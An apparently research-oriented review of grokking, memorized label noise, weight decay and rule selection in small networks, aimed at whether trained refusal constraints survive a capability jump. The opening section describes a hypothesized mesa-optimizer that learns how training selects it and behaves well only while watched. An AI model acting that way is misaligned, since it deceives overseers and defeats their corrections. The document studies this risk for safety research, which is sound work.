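*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* argues that grokking could supply the missing agent. A mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer, is a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The post imagines a network that learns by reward and has memorized the best action for every situation in a complicated but regular environment. A circuit that plans could be much simpler than the memorized list. At first its plans might match the list in only a few situations, but it could take those over if

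cost of storing the actions > cost of the planner + cost of specifying when to use it

where cost means complexity, which regularization penalizes. If each stored action costs 10 units, the planner costs 200 and specifying the situations costs 100, the planner is cheaper once it covers more than 30 situations. An improved planner would cover more of them and take over more of the network. This is close to the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma's group, with a planner in place of the addition circuit.

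The danger, according to the post, is that training selects the planner only for matching the memorized actions, so what it would pursue in other situations is arbitrary. If the planner was much better than the mechanism it replaced, it might even have enough spare capacity to work out how training selects it, and then behave well only while that selection lasts.

The commenter LawrenceC replied that grokking does not provide a mechanism for this, because the setups that produce it differ materially from large language model training. LawrenceC took grokking to suggest, more generally, that simple solutions that generalize often exist, but that many parts of a network must line up before they work. The post also assumes that a planner is simpler than the list it replaces, and that training can reach the planner by small steps. Modular addition gives no evidence for either assumption.

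However, networks can learn to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its designers did not give it a model of the game, but it developed an internal map of the board and appears to search that map for sequences of moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies a planning process and a learned value function in a Sokoban network, and presents this as proof that some mesa-optimizers act as agents. These networks do not show that grokking produces planners, because a planner could form during ordinary training without replacing a memorized list.

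A constraint in Sokoban could come under something like the pressure that is missing in modular addition. If training taught the network never to push a box across a certain square, and the shortest solution ran through that square, the constraint would make the task harder. The network would still have no model of its own training and no reason to deceive anyone. Researchers would also lose the ability to check every question, as they can with the 12,769 in modular addition.

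## Does weight decay erase a constraint stored as memorized exceptions?

Before it groks, a network can only store a ban on certain sums as a list of refusals, much as it would store random wrong answers. Several groups have trained networks on addition tables that contain wrong answers, and found that what happens to this kind of stored list when a network groks depends mainly on the strength of the weight decay.

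### Four strengths of weight decay

In *To Grok or Not to Grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues trained small networks to add modulo 97, using half of the addition table, or about 4,700 pairs. They replaced the labels of 35% of these pairs, about 1,650, with random answers. No rule connects these labels, so a network can reproduce them only by storing each one as an exception. All test labels were correct. Each network had one hidden layer of 500 units that square their input, and trained for 2,000 steps.

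| Weight decay | Test questions | Wrong labels in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all correct | Nearly all kept |
| 5 | Nearly all correct | Some kept, the rest replaced by the true sums |
| 15 | All correct | All dropped and replaced by the true sums |
| 20 | All correct, then down to chance | Dropped, and then the true sums lost as well |

At a weight decay of 15, training accuracy settles at about 65%, because the output of a network that adds perfectly does not match the 35% of labels that are wrong. The network is more accurate on unseen questions than on its training questions. Doshi and colleagues call this full inversion, and the mixed result at a weight decay of 5 partial inversion.

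The run without weight decay matters most for the comparison with the sharp left turn because the network learned to add and still reproduced nearly all its exceptions. Learning the general rule did not by itself remove the exceptions, which disappeared only when a separate pressure acted on them.

With weight decay, the network first groks and reaches high accuracy on both the training and test questions, with the exceptions still memorized. It unlearns the exceptions later, and its training accuracy falls suddenly from 100% to about 65%. A constraint stored this way would therefore still be intact right after grokking.

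The collapse at 20 is a different kind of failure. The network generalizes and drops the exceptions, but its weights then keep shrinking until it can do nothing. Doshi and colleagues found this only in grokked networks that used units such as squaring units and an adaptive optimizer, and it did not occur with ReLU units. In a test of constraints, a collapsed network would appear to have stopped refusing even though it could no longer do anything useful, so the researcher would also have to check the ordinary sums.

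The particular values of weight decay do not carry over to other setups. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Doshi and colleagues used, a weight decay of 15 removes 15% of every weight at each step, compared with 0.1% in the runs by Nanda's group. But the same sequence appears elsewhere. In the runs by Wang and colleagues with a tenth of the labels wrong, the network learned both the rule and the wrong labels at a weight decay of 0.0001. At 0.0005 it kept the rule and dropped the wrong labels, and at 0.001 its weights shrank to zero. (These numbers are small partly because Wang and colleagues used a different optimizer, Adam, which needs about a thousandth of the weight decay that AdamW needs for a similar effect.)

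Whether a network drops its exceptions also depends on its loss function, architecture and size. Doshi and colleagues found that networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among answers, needed much more regularization to drop the exceptions than networks trained with squared error, and did so only within a narrow band of weight decay. One-layer transformers also dropped them, but only with weight decay. Larger networks retain exceptions more easily. Liu and Lu (2026) found in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* that under stronger weight decay, a network had to be larger to store all its wrong labels. The same weight decay might therefore erase a constraint in a narrow network but not in a wide one.

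The effect also occurs outside arithmetic. Doshi and colleagues saw full inversion in a network that classified handwritten digits. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests a variant of weight decay that pushes weight matrices towards low rank. On handwritten digits with 60% wrong labels, the variant gave test accuracy almost 18 percentage points higher than ordinary weight decay, and the network memorized fewer of the wrong labels.

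### Finding the exceptions inside the network

Doshi and colleagues also looked for the place where the network stores its exceptions. The weights of a unit that helps with addition follow a wave, as in the circuit that Nanda's group took apart, and those of a memorizing unit follow no regular pattern. To tell them apart, the researchers split each unit's weights into frequencies and computed the inverse participation ratio:

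IPR = Σ|xₖ|⁴ / (Σ|xₖ|²)²

where xₖ is the strength of the k-th frequency component. A unit with all its strength in one component scores 1, and a unit that spreads it evenly over all 97 scores 1/97, or about 0.01. Without weight decay, the units formed two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores.

The researchers then deleted units one at a time. Deleting the least periodic units first steadily lowered accuracy on the wrong labels, while the network still did well on test questions and correctly labeled training questions. Deleting the most periodic units first lowered test accuracy, but the network kept reproducing the wrong labels. This is good evidence that different units were responsible for the rule and for the exceptions.

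The deletions also revealed exceptions that the network had stored but no longer output. At a weight decay of 5, removing the periodic units increased the number of wrong labels that the network reproduced. The memorizing units still held those labels, but the addition circuit had been giving the true sums higher scores. At a weight decay of 15, the same deletion restored very few wrong labels because few memorizing units were left.

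The scores on wrongly labeled pairs fit this account. In the examples that Doshi and colleagues plotted, the wrong label scored above the true sum without weight decay, about level with it at a weight decay of 5, and far below it at 15, though a small peak remained at the wrong label.

A constraint can therefore stop affecting a network's answers before it disappears from the weights. In an extreme case, batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output, left the memorizing units in place in the networks with one hidden layer but shrank their outputs. These networks gave the true sums while still storing much of what they needed to reproduce the exceptions. If a network stopped refusing banned pairs, a researcher could delete the addition circuit and see whether the refusals returned.

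### A rule hidden under the exceptions

Liu and Lu found the opposite case, in which the exceptions hide the rule. They trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the addition table modulo 113, with various shares of the labels wrong. At the highest share, 80%, only about 1,300 of the 6,400 training pairs had the right answer. The networks memorized the labels and did badly on the test set, yet their weights contained a nearly perfect method for adding.

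Liu and Lu extracted it with a filter:

1. Each hidden unit has three sets of weights: one for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. They split the answer weights into frequencies and found the strongest.
2. They kept only that frequency in all three sets and discarded everything else.
3. They ran the network with the filtered weights on the test questions.

The filtered network answered almost all test questions correctly, even after training with 80% wrong labels. A second network that Liu and Lu built from the discarded parts could still reproduce most of the wrong labels but could barely add.

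The filter leaves only one frequency, so it makes any set of weights look like a wave. But a unit adds correctly only if the shift in its answer wave equals the sum of the shifts in its two input waves. Liu and Lu found that these shifts matched closely, and the filter does not adjust them, so it did not create the rule. Liu and Lu also replaced the ReLU function in the trained networks with a squaring function. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell, so the exceptions depended on the details of the units and the rule did not.

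A similar filter worked less completely on a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%.

Deleting whole units was much less effective than filtering. This seems to conflict with the clean separation that Doshi and colleagues reported, but the networks they pruned already answered nearly every test question correctly, so the remaining units only had to preserve the rule. Liu and Lu instead tried to recover a rule that the exceptions had hidden, and found it spread across many units that also stored wrong labels. Deleting units helped most when few labels were wrong. Liu and Lu's filter works only because researchers already know that networks add with waves. A developer looking for a hidden ability in a larger model would usually lack that kind of knowledge.

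In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied small language models trained to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the training answers wrong. The trained models reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly. One layer before the end, the researchers could read off the correct first digit for about half of these examples, and the memorized digit for only about a tenth. The final layer replaced the correct digit with the memorized one. Similarly, a network that refuses to answer 5 + 60 might still compute 65 internally. If so, its ability to add would be intact, and removing the refusal would expose the answer without further training.

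These models learned to add before they memorized the exceptions. By step 4,000 they gave the true sum for nearly all the wrongly labeled training examples, and they began switching to the wrong labels only after step 5,000. Du and colleagues concluded that the memorized answers depended on the model's normal reasoning. In a separate task that required combining two facts, erasing the model's record of the intermediate step damaged its memory of the wrong answers too, although it could have stored them without that step. A constraint trained in before grokking has no addition circuit to build on, so it may be stored differently from the exceptions that Du and colleagues studied.

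### Which labels a network learns first

To test an early constraint, the experimenter needs the network to learn it well before the jump. Liu and Lu's results are encouraging because their networks learned wrong labels faster than correct ones in the first epochs of training.

This reverses the usual pattern, described in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), in which models learn consistent structure first and fit wrong labels later. The reversal is brief. In Liu and Lu's test on handwritten digits with 5% wrong labels, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after one epoch, but 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the correct ones after two. The effect also depends on using the whole training set at every step. Small batches each contain different wrong labels, so the push towards any one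 of them is less steady.

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by counting how many other training pairs reinforce each pair early in training. Two pairs reinforce each other if they share both an input number and a label. This never happens in a correct addition table, because 5 + 60 and 5 + 61 can't have the same answer, but it can happen when some labels are random. On a full table with 10% wrong labels, a wrongly labeled pair shares a number and a label with about two other pairs on average, compared with about 0.2 for a correctly labeled pair.

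By this count, a network should learn refusals even faster, because they all have the same label. If first numbers below 11 are banned and 30% of the table is used for training, each refusal shares its first number and label with about 33 others. Wang and colleagues derived their result for networks with small initial weights, so this is a prediction for the constraint experiment, not something they observed.

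### Why exceptions cost more than the rule

The circuit-efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues explains why weight decay removes memorized exceptions but keeps the rule. A single addition circuit computes every sum, while each exception requires some additional parameter norm.

A simple model gives an idea of the scale. Suppose each exception uses weights that do nothing else, and that their squared norm is s. Then K exceptions need a squared norm of K × s, and the weight decay penalty is

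λ × K × s

so the penalty grows in proportion to the number of exceptions and the norm itself grows with the square root. Going from 400 exceptions to 1,600 would quadruple the penalty and double the norm.

The benefit of storing exceptions grows at the same rate, however. The training loss is an average over all D training examples, so getting one exception wrong adds ℓ/D to it, where ℓ is the loss on that example. Storing the exception lowers the total only if

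λ × s < ℓ / D

The condition does not depend on K, so a short list of exceptions is no safer than a long one, because weight decay acts on each entry separately. It does depend on the strength of the weight decay and the size of the training set. The condition also suggests that repeating a constraint's examples can protect it. If each example appears ten times as often, it counts about ten times as much in the loss, and the network should still retain it under about ten times as much weight decay.

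The rule can withstand much stronger weight decay than the exceptions, because one circuit serves every correctly labeled example. If that circuit needed as much squared norm as 300 exceptions and answered 3,000 training pairs, it would be worth keeping at up to ten times the weight decay at which the exceptions stop being worth keeping. This gives three ranges of weight decay, which match the experiments. The network keeps both the rule and the exceptions when weight decay is weak, only the rule when it is stronger, and neither when it is very strong.

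The model also fits an otherwise surprising finding by Doshi and colleagues. Some of their networks replaced part of their wrong labels with true sums without any weight decay, but only when training data was plentiful. A larger training set makes each exception a smaller part of the loss, so a weak pressure other than weight decay could be enough to remove it.

Lack of storage space is a less likely explanation. Song and Ye estimated that small transformers can store 0.785 bits per weight. At that rate, the 145,500 weights of the network that Doshi and colleagues trained could store roughly 114,000 bits, about ten times the 11,000 or so bits in the wrong labels.

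The partial inversion at a weight decay of 5 shows that some real exceptions are easier for the network to keep than others. Exceptions can also share weights, which makes them easier to keep, or interfere with each other, which makes them harder to keep. The model is best for comparing settings, and nobody has measured s for refusals.

The theory also suggests why the network generalizes before it drops the exceptions, a question that Doshi and colleagues leave open. Once the addition circuit works, the stored copies of ordinary answers are redundant, but the exceptions are still needed because the circuit's answers don't match their training labels. The loss gradient therefore preserves the exceptions for longer than the ordinary stored answers.

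### What random labels leave open

In one respect, these experiments are a harsh test of a constraint, because random labels have no pattern and the network has to memorize each one separately. A constraint such as "refuse when the first number is below 11" can be learned as a single rule. That rule would take far less weight norm than 373 separate refusals, and it might survive weight decay that removes a random list.

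The experiments are a mild test because the wrong labels stayed in the training set, so the loss pushed the network to reproduce them at every step. A weight decay of 15 erased the memorized labels anyway. A constraint that later training no longer reinforces would have no such protection.

The architecture can also prevent a network from storing all the exceptions, before weight decay has any effect. Liu and Lu tested networks that use the same weights for both inputs, so they must give the same answer to a + b and b + a. These networks could not store all the random wrong labels, which usually break that symmetry. When Liu and Lu gave both orders the same wrong label, large enough networks stored them all. If such a network were trained with a ban on 5 + 60 but not on 60 + 5, the constraint would fail for reasons unrelated to grokking.

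### Withdrawing the examples before the jump

The case closest to Soares's forecast is one where developers train a constraint into a system and later training no longer includes it. In the arithmetic version, the experimenter removes the refusal examples from the training set after the network memorizes them but before it groks. None of the label-noise experiments did this, so we have to predict the result from the argument about the weight-decay penalty and measurements of how fast the weights shrink.

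In the simple model above, storing an exception stops reducing the loss, because a mistake on a pair outside the training set adds nothing to the loss. Even weak weight decay should then eventually remove the refusals, so the question is how much of them is left at the jump.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports that in 14 runs that grokked, the total weight norm at generalization was a median of 0.42 times its value at memorization (interquartile range 0.31 to 0.54). Weights that nothing maintains should shrink at least roughly that much, since the total also includes the growing addition circuit.

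Weight decay shrinks the network's output more than its weights. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the signal passes through two sets of weights, so shrinking both to 0.42 of their size reduces the output to 0.42², or about 18%. With squaring units, the input weights count twice, so the output falls to 0.42³, or about 7%. If the refusal led the true sum by 10 points at memorization, its lead would be about 1.8 points in the ReLU network at the time of the jump. That would still produce a refusal if nothing else had changed. But an addition circuit that put the true sum 6 points ahead would override it, and the network would answer the banned pair.

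Two things could slow this down. First, the refusals may share weights with stored answers to ordinary sums. The loss would then maintain those weights until the addition circuit made the stored answers redundant, and the refusals would disappear with those answers during cleanup. Du and colleagues give some reason to expect sharing, since their models spread each memorized answer over several parts of the input and intermediate results. Second, withdrawn refusals might remain in the network if there is no weight decay, as the wrong labels did in the zero-decay run, although training on the other examples could still overwrite them.

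In ungrokking, a network loses a general rule after researchers remove training examples. This is an imperfect precedent because the withdrawn refusals are memorized answers, not a rule.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) reports the nearest experiment on forgetting chosen examples. Liang and Li trained image classifiers, then tried to make them forget between 15% and 50% of the training images in two of the ten categories. They applied five standard unlearning methods to versions saved before and after grokking. The grokked versions forgot more of the chosen images and lost less accuracy on the rest. One method trains the network to match its old outputs on the images it should keep and to depart from them on the others. With this method, a simple network's accuracy on the images to be forgotten fell to 25% when it started from the version saved before grokking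 and to 4% when it started from the grokked one.

Liang and Li attribute the difference to the network storing what it has learned in a more modular way, so a method can change one part without damaging others. If that is right, a constraint might be easier to remove after grokking than before. The evidence is indirect, though. Their methods mostly actively push the network to forget, whereas withdrawn refusals only stop being reinforced. Their image classifiers also improved much less at grokking than networks trained on addition do. In one case, test accuracy rose from about 74% to 81%.

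## Which rule does the network learn when several fit its data?

The rule behind a network's refusals may change even if the network still refuses every pair it was taught to refuse, because a limited set of examples usually fits more than one rule. Some of these rules give the same answer to every question and differ only in their internal computation, while others agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. The disagreements are what matter for alignment, since a constraint has to hold in situations that its examples did not cover.

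### Different algorithms with the same answers

The network that Nanda's group reverse-engineered adds numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found another method, which they called the pizza algorithm, in slightly different networks.

The pizza algorithm places the numbers on the same kind of circle but uses the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 5 is in the direction of 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 is in the direction of 9. Both pairs add up to 6, since 8 + 10 is 18, or 6 after a full turn. The directions 3 and 9 are on one line through the center. The midpoints of all pairs with the sum 6 fall on that line, and every other sum has its own line, so the nearest line gives the answer. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

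The network has to treat opposite ends of a line as equivalent. If the halfway point lies at angle t, the angle of the sum is 2t, and

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

so absolute values are enough to recover the sum. ReLU units produce absolute values easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The clock algorithm has to multiply the two inputs together, which a transformer can do in its attention layer, the part that controls how much each position in the input influences the others.

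The pizza algorithm has a weakness when two numbers lie nearly opposite each other. On the dial, the halfway points of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both fall at the center, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score for candidate c on one circle is therefore

|cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)| × cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

which is the clock score multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite points. Networks make up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network that added modulo 59, it answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4%.

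The architecture largely determines which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with constant attention, which gives every input the same weight. Networks with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, and those with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm, probably because wide layers can do more of the computation without attention. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms, and many fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged their numbers in near-perfect circles.

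The difference between the clock and pizza algorithms may be smaller than it first seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of one-layer networks and found nearly the same activity in the first hidden layer whether attention was ordinary or constant. They also found the halfway points of the pizza algorithm in the first layer of a clock network that Zhong's group had published. They conclude that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally. Both kinds of network give the correct sum the highest final score, but the scores also depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

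Researchers have had a similar dispute about how networks combine rearrangements of five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the rearrangement whose matrix matches the product. Addition on a circle is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. The matrices come in several families, called irreducible representations, and a network may use one or more of them.

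Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each hidden unit tests a simple fact about the result, such as whether object 1 ends up in place 5. That happens exactly when the first rearrangement moves object 1 to some place and the second moves whatever is in that place to place 5. The unit assigns a number to each possible intermediate place, with opposite signs for the two inputs, so when the places match, the numbers cancel and the unit outputs zero. Other units test the other combinations of object and place, and the 25 tests together identify the result. Stander and colleagues took the disagreement as a warning that even a network this simple is hard to interpret with confidence.

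McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that one general algorithm lies behind these accounts. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a sum modulo a large number into sums modulo its factors. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be broken up this way, but the networks do something similar with approximate groups, because each unit responds to answers that lie close together on one circle. Each circle narrows down the candidates, and the right answer is the one that fits all of them.

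They also prove a result about how many circles a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every rival by more than δm points with probability at least ρ when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times as large needs only eight. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues tested this account on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and it fits Stander's results on rearrangements. They present its extension to every kind of group multiplication as a conjecture, because they did not test the many groups between these two.

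These disputes matter less for a test of constraints than for interpretability, because all the algorithms answer every question correctly. They could still affect when a refusal fails. With the five circles from Nanda's network, the pizza formula gives the right answer a total score of 5 for 5 + 5 but about 3.6 for 5 + 60. If the network had to refuse sums whose first number was below 11, and refusal had a fixed score, the addition circuit would override the refusal of 5 + 5 before that of 5 + 60. An experimenter who saw only some refusals fail might mistake this for a change in the rule.

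### Rules that disagree outside the training data

Two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that predicting their behavior requires knowing which algorithm training found. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with 270 small transformers. The networks had to label sequences of brackets as true or false, and the training data fitted two rules:

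- **Equal count:** a sequence is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- **Nesting:** a sequence is true if every closing bracket also matches an earlier opening one.

The sequence (())() is true under both rules, and) is false under both. The sequence ))(( has equal counts but is not nested, so the rules disagree about it. Li and colleagues left all such sequences out of training and used 1,000 of them as a test. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences of the ordinary kind, but they treated the test sequences very differently:

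| Layers | Always equal count | Nesting at least 90% of the time | First bracket | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (90 networks) | 61 | 0 | 18 | 11 |
| 2 (90 networks) | 0 | 15 | 0 | 75 |
| 3 (90 networks) | 5 | 13 | 0 | 72 |

The 18 networks in the "first bracket" column classified a test sequence as true if it began with an opening bracket. The experimenters had not planned for this rule. It gets half of the false training examples wrong, so the networks must have used something better on ordinary sequences. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is a leftover from early training, which the networks learned to suppress on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. All 18 had one layer and trained without weight decay, while every one-layer network with weight decay learned to count.

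The leftover rule may be a model for an early constraint. A constraint that seems to have disappeared could still control behavior on inputs unlike the training data, and ordinary test questions would not reveal this.

Depth and weight decay had the largest effect on which rule a network learned. Weight decay moved networks with one or three layers towards counting and those with two layers towards nesting, so neither rule was the simpler one for every network. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training examples sometimes differed by more than 90 percentage points in the share of test sequences they classified by the nesting rule.

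### Predicting the rule from inside the network

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule from its activity on ordinary sequences alone. They looked for attention heads (separate units of an attention layer) that responded differently to positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. A network would need to detect such positions to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most test sequences. The method missed about a third of the networks that followed the rule.

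They also scored the method by how often it ranked a random nesting network above a random network of another kind, where guessing gives 0.5. The attention heads scored 0.85 on networks that had not been used to develop the predictions, and the training settings alone scored 0.95. But when the networks came from a combination of depth and weight decay missing from the earlier data, the attention heads did better, scoring 0.73 against 0.54 for the settings.

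The heads that predicted the nesting rule did not always produce it. Li and colleagues made each network's attention uniform across positions. Some networks then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but others followed it more often, so their heads had been suppressing the rule they predicted. The change lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences by only 0.6% on average. In the constraint experiment, then, deleting a suspected refusal circuit and checking familiar sums would be a poor test of what the circuit does on unfamiliar ones.

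### Structural grokking

Most networks that learned the nesting rule did so long after they had mastered ordinary sequences. Li and colleagues identify this as structural grokking, which Shikhar Murty and colleagues reported in 2023 in transformers that learned hierarchical structure. Both groups found that networks of medium depth were the most likely to learn such structure.

A network can learn to turn a statement into a question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by using the sentence's hierarchical structure and moving the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules move the first "does" in "My dog does like the ravens that do dance". In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary belongs to the inner clause, so the main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" and the first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Li and colleagues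 trained 79 transformers, which differed essentially only in their random seeds, on sentences where both rules gave the same question. All of them were perfect on ordinary sentences. On sentences where the rules differed, they split into a group that favored the main-clause rule and another that favored the first-verb rule.

In structural grokking, accuracy on ordinary test questions is already near perfect before the network switches rules, and the switch shows up only on inputs where the rules disagree. Developers who monitored only ordinary test scores would miss it. The meaning of a learned constraint could change in the same way, either during the jump in capabilities or some time after it.

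### Shortcuts and uneven data

A few training examples that contradict the wrong rule can be enough to eliminate it, but their effect depends on the network. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The networks could use a shortcut and check only whether the largest number was odd or even. For 3, 8, 5, 2 and 1, the sum is 19 and the largest number is 8, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

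Chou and Hoang varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut was right. They then counted how many of 30 runs ever answered every question correctly on a test set where the shortcut was always wrong:

| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

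In the one-layer networks, as expected, the shortcut was most harmful when it was right most often. In the two-layer networks, a more reliable shortcut made the true rule more likely to emerge. Chou and Hoang explain this by how quickly the network masters the shortcut. Once it answers 90% of the examples correctly, their loss is close to zero and they barely change the weights, so the remaining 10% provide most of the pressure. If only the number of examples mattered, the imbalance would be 9 to 1. The measured ratio at the end of training was about 9 in the one-layer networks and 17 in the two-layer ones. A larger network seems able to use this pressure to learn the true rule, while a smaller one stays with the shortcut.

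The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and the effect of depth varied by task. When the networks had to find the remainder of the sum after division by 3, with the largest number again as the shortcut, a one-layer network succeeded in half of its runs, more often than any two-layer network did. Some networks also lost the true rule after learning it. With four times the weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer networks reached a perfect score in the 90% condition, but 15 of them later fell back to nearly the score that the shortcut gives.

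### A constraint with two readings

Suppose a network adds modulo 113, and an experimenter wants it to refuse any question that contains a flag symbol. By mistake, all the flagged training questions have the sum 7, and none of the unflagged ones do. The training data then fit both the rule "refuse flagged questions" and the rule "refuse questions whose sum is 7". The table shows where the two rules differ.

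| Question | Refuse if there is a flag (intended) | Refuse if the sum is 7 (unintended) | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| flag, 100 + 20 | refuse | refuse | This type is |
| no flag, 100 + 30 | 17 | 17 | This type is |
| flag, 100 + 30 | refuse | 17 | No |
| no flag, 100 + 20 | 7 | refuse | No |

If the network trains on 30% of the table, about 34 training questions have the flag. The jump could replace the intended rule in three steps:

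1. Before the jump, the only useful pattern in the refusals is the flag, since the network can't yet add unseen pairs. The network connects the flag with refusal, and it correctly refuses the unseen question "flag, 100 + 30". The constraint appears to generalize.
2. An addition circuit forms. No training question has 7 as its answer, and "refuse" is the label wherever 7 would have been. The circuit can therefore treat "refuse" as the name of the answer 7, at little extra cost.
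3. The flag is now redundant. Weight decay shrinks the weights that connect it to refusal until the addition circuit outweighs them. The network then answers "flag, 100 + 30" with 17 and refuses to add 100 and 20 even without a flag.

The network gets every training question right throughout. The constraint fails even though its examples stay in the training data, because a different rule fits them equally well.

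Nobody has run this experiment, and the network might keep the flag rule. Connecting one symbol to one output takes few weights, and once the flag produces the right answers, the loss on those questions is small, so training does little to make the addition circuit learn them. The network might also keep both connections and refuse in either case. Under the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma's group, it should end up with the more efficient connection. The bracket study gives some reason to think a late change of rule is possible, since some of its networks settled on a rule for the ambiguous sequences long after they had fitted the ordinary ones, though no training example required it.

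Including flagged questions with other sums would remove the ambiguity, because the unintended rule would get them wrong. A test made up only of questions like those in the first two rows of the table could not distinguish the rules, however many questions it contained. A developer could make the same mistake less visibly by training a language model to refuse dangerous requests that all happen to concern one subject.

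### Is the rule a free parameter?

Soares argues that the pressure towards good reasoning does not determine a system's goal. The bracket networks are a simple illustration. All of them learned to label ordinary sequences almost perfectly, but this ability did not determine which rule they followed when the rules gave different labels.

But the choice was often far from random. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay learned to count, while almost none of the two-layer networks favored counting. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks to combine rearrangements, varying only the random seed. Most used the same two families of matrices, though some used others. Jeong and colleagues trace part of this regularity to the symmetry of the task, since a representation that respects the symmetry can contain only complete families. The two smallest families that suffice on their own are the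 same size. Different random choices of training data changed the delay by tens of thousands of steps but did not change which rule the network learned.

These preferences do not reliably favor the most efficient solution. In the networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues, the less common of the two tied families would have performed better for the same weight norm. The preferences also match what an experimenter wants only by coincidence. For example, someone who wanted the nesting rule would have been lucky with two layers but not with one.

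A consistent bias would still help developers if they could measure it in advance, since they could choose a design that tends towards the intended rule. But training settings predicted the rule well for combinations the researchers had already tried and hardly at all for new ones. A system that had just become far more capable than any before it would be a new case, so developers might not be able to predict which rule it would learn.

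These results don't show how often real training data fits more than one goal. Li and colleagues built their training data so that two rules would fit it equally well, whereas Soares claims that this happens with goals without anyone arranging it.

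## How would one run the experiment, and what would each result mean?

Nobody appears to have published results from this experiment as of December 2026, so the design below is a proposal. Two recent studies of language models resemble parts of it.

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) describes a small language model that learned a rule and then lost it in the same training run. After a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because", the model should continue with "she" instead of "he", the more common word. By step 925 it did so on 94% of test phrases. By about step 3,500 it almost never did, although the training text still contained examples of the rule, and the change did not show in the training loss. The model still continued "Tom cried because" with "he", so it could still handle such sentences and had lost only the rule. Replacing the rule's examples with counterexamples destroyed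 the rule in text where it had survived, but adding examples back where it had collapsed did not restore it.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after training meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior. Further training on harmless examples could erase the new behavior while the model's score on a hard science test stayed intact. Mixing harmless examples written by the model itself into the training from the start preserved both. Neither study had a memorizing network that later grokked, which modular addition would supply.

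### The task and the counts

The starting point is the setup of Nanda and colleagues: a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, trained with AdamW at a weight decay of 1 for 40,000 epochs on 30% of the table. The experimenter adds a 114th output symbol, "refuse". In one version of the experiment, the network must refuse every pair whose first number is between 0 and 10. In the other, it must refuse every pair whose sum modulo 113 is between 0 and 10. Both bans cover the same number of pairs:

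| | Banned pairs | Allowed pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 373 | 3,458 | 3,831 |
| Held out | 870 | 8,068 | 8,938 |
| Whole table | 1,243 | 11,526 | 12,769 |

The experimenter should draw 30% of the banned pairs and 30% of the allowed pairs separately for training. A single random draw from the whole table would make the number of banned training pairs vary by about 15 between seeds.

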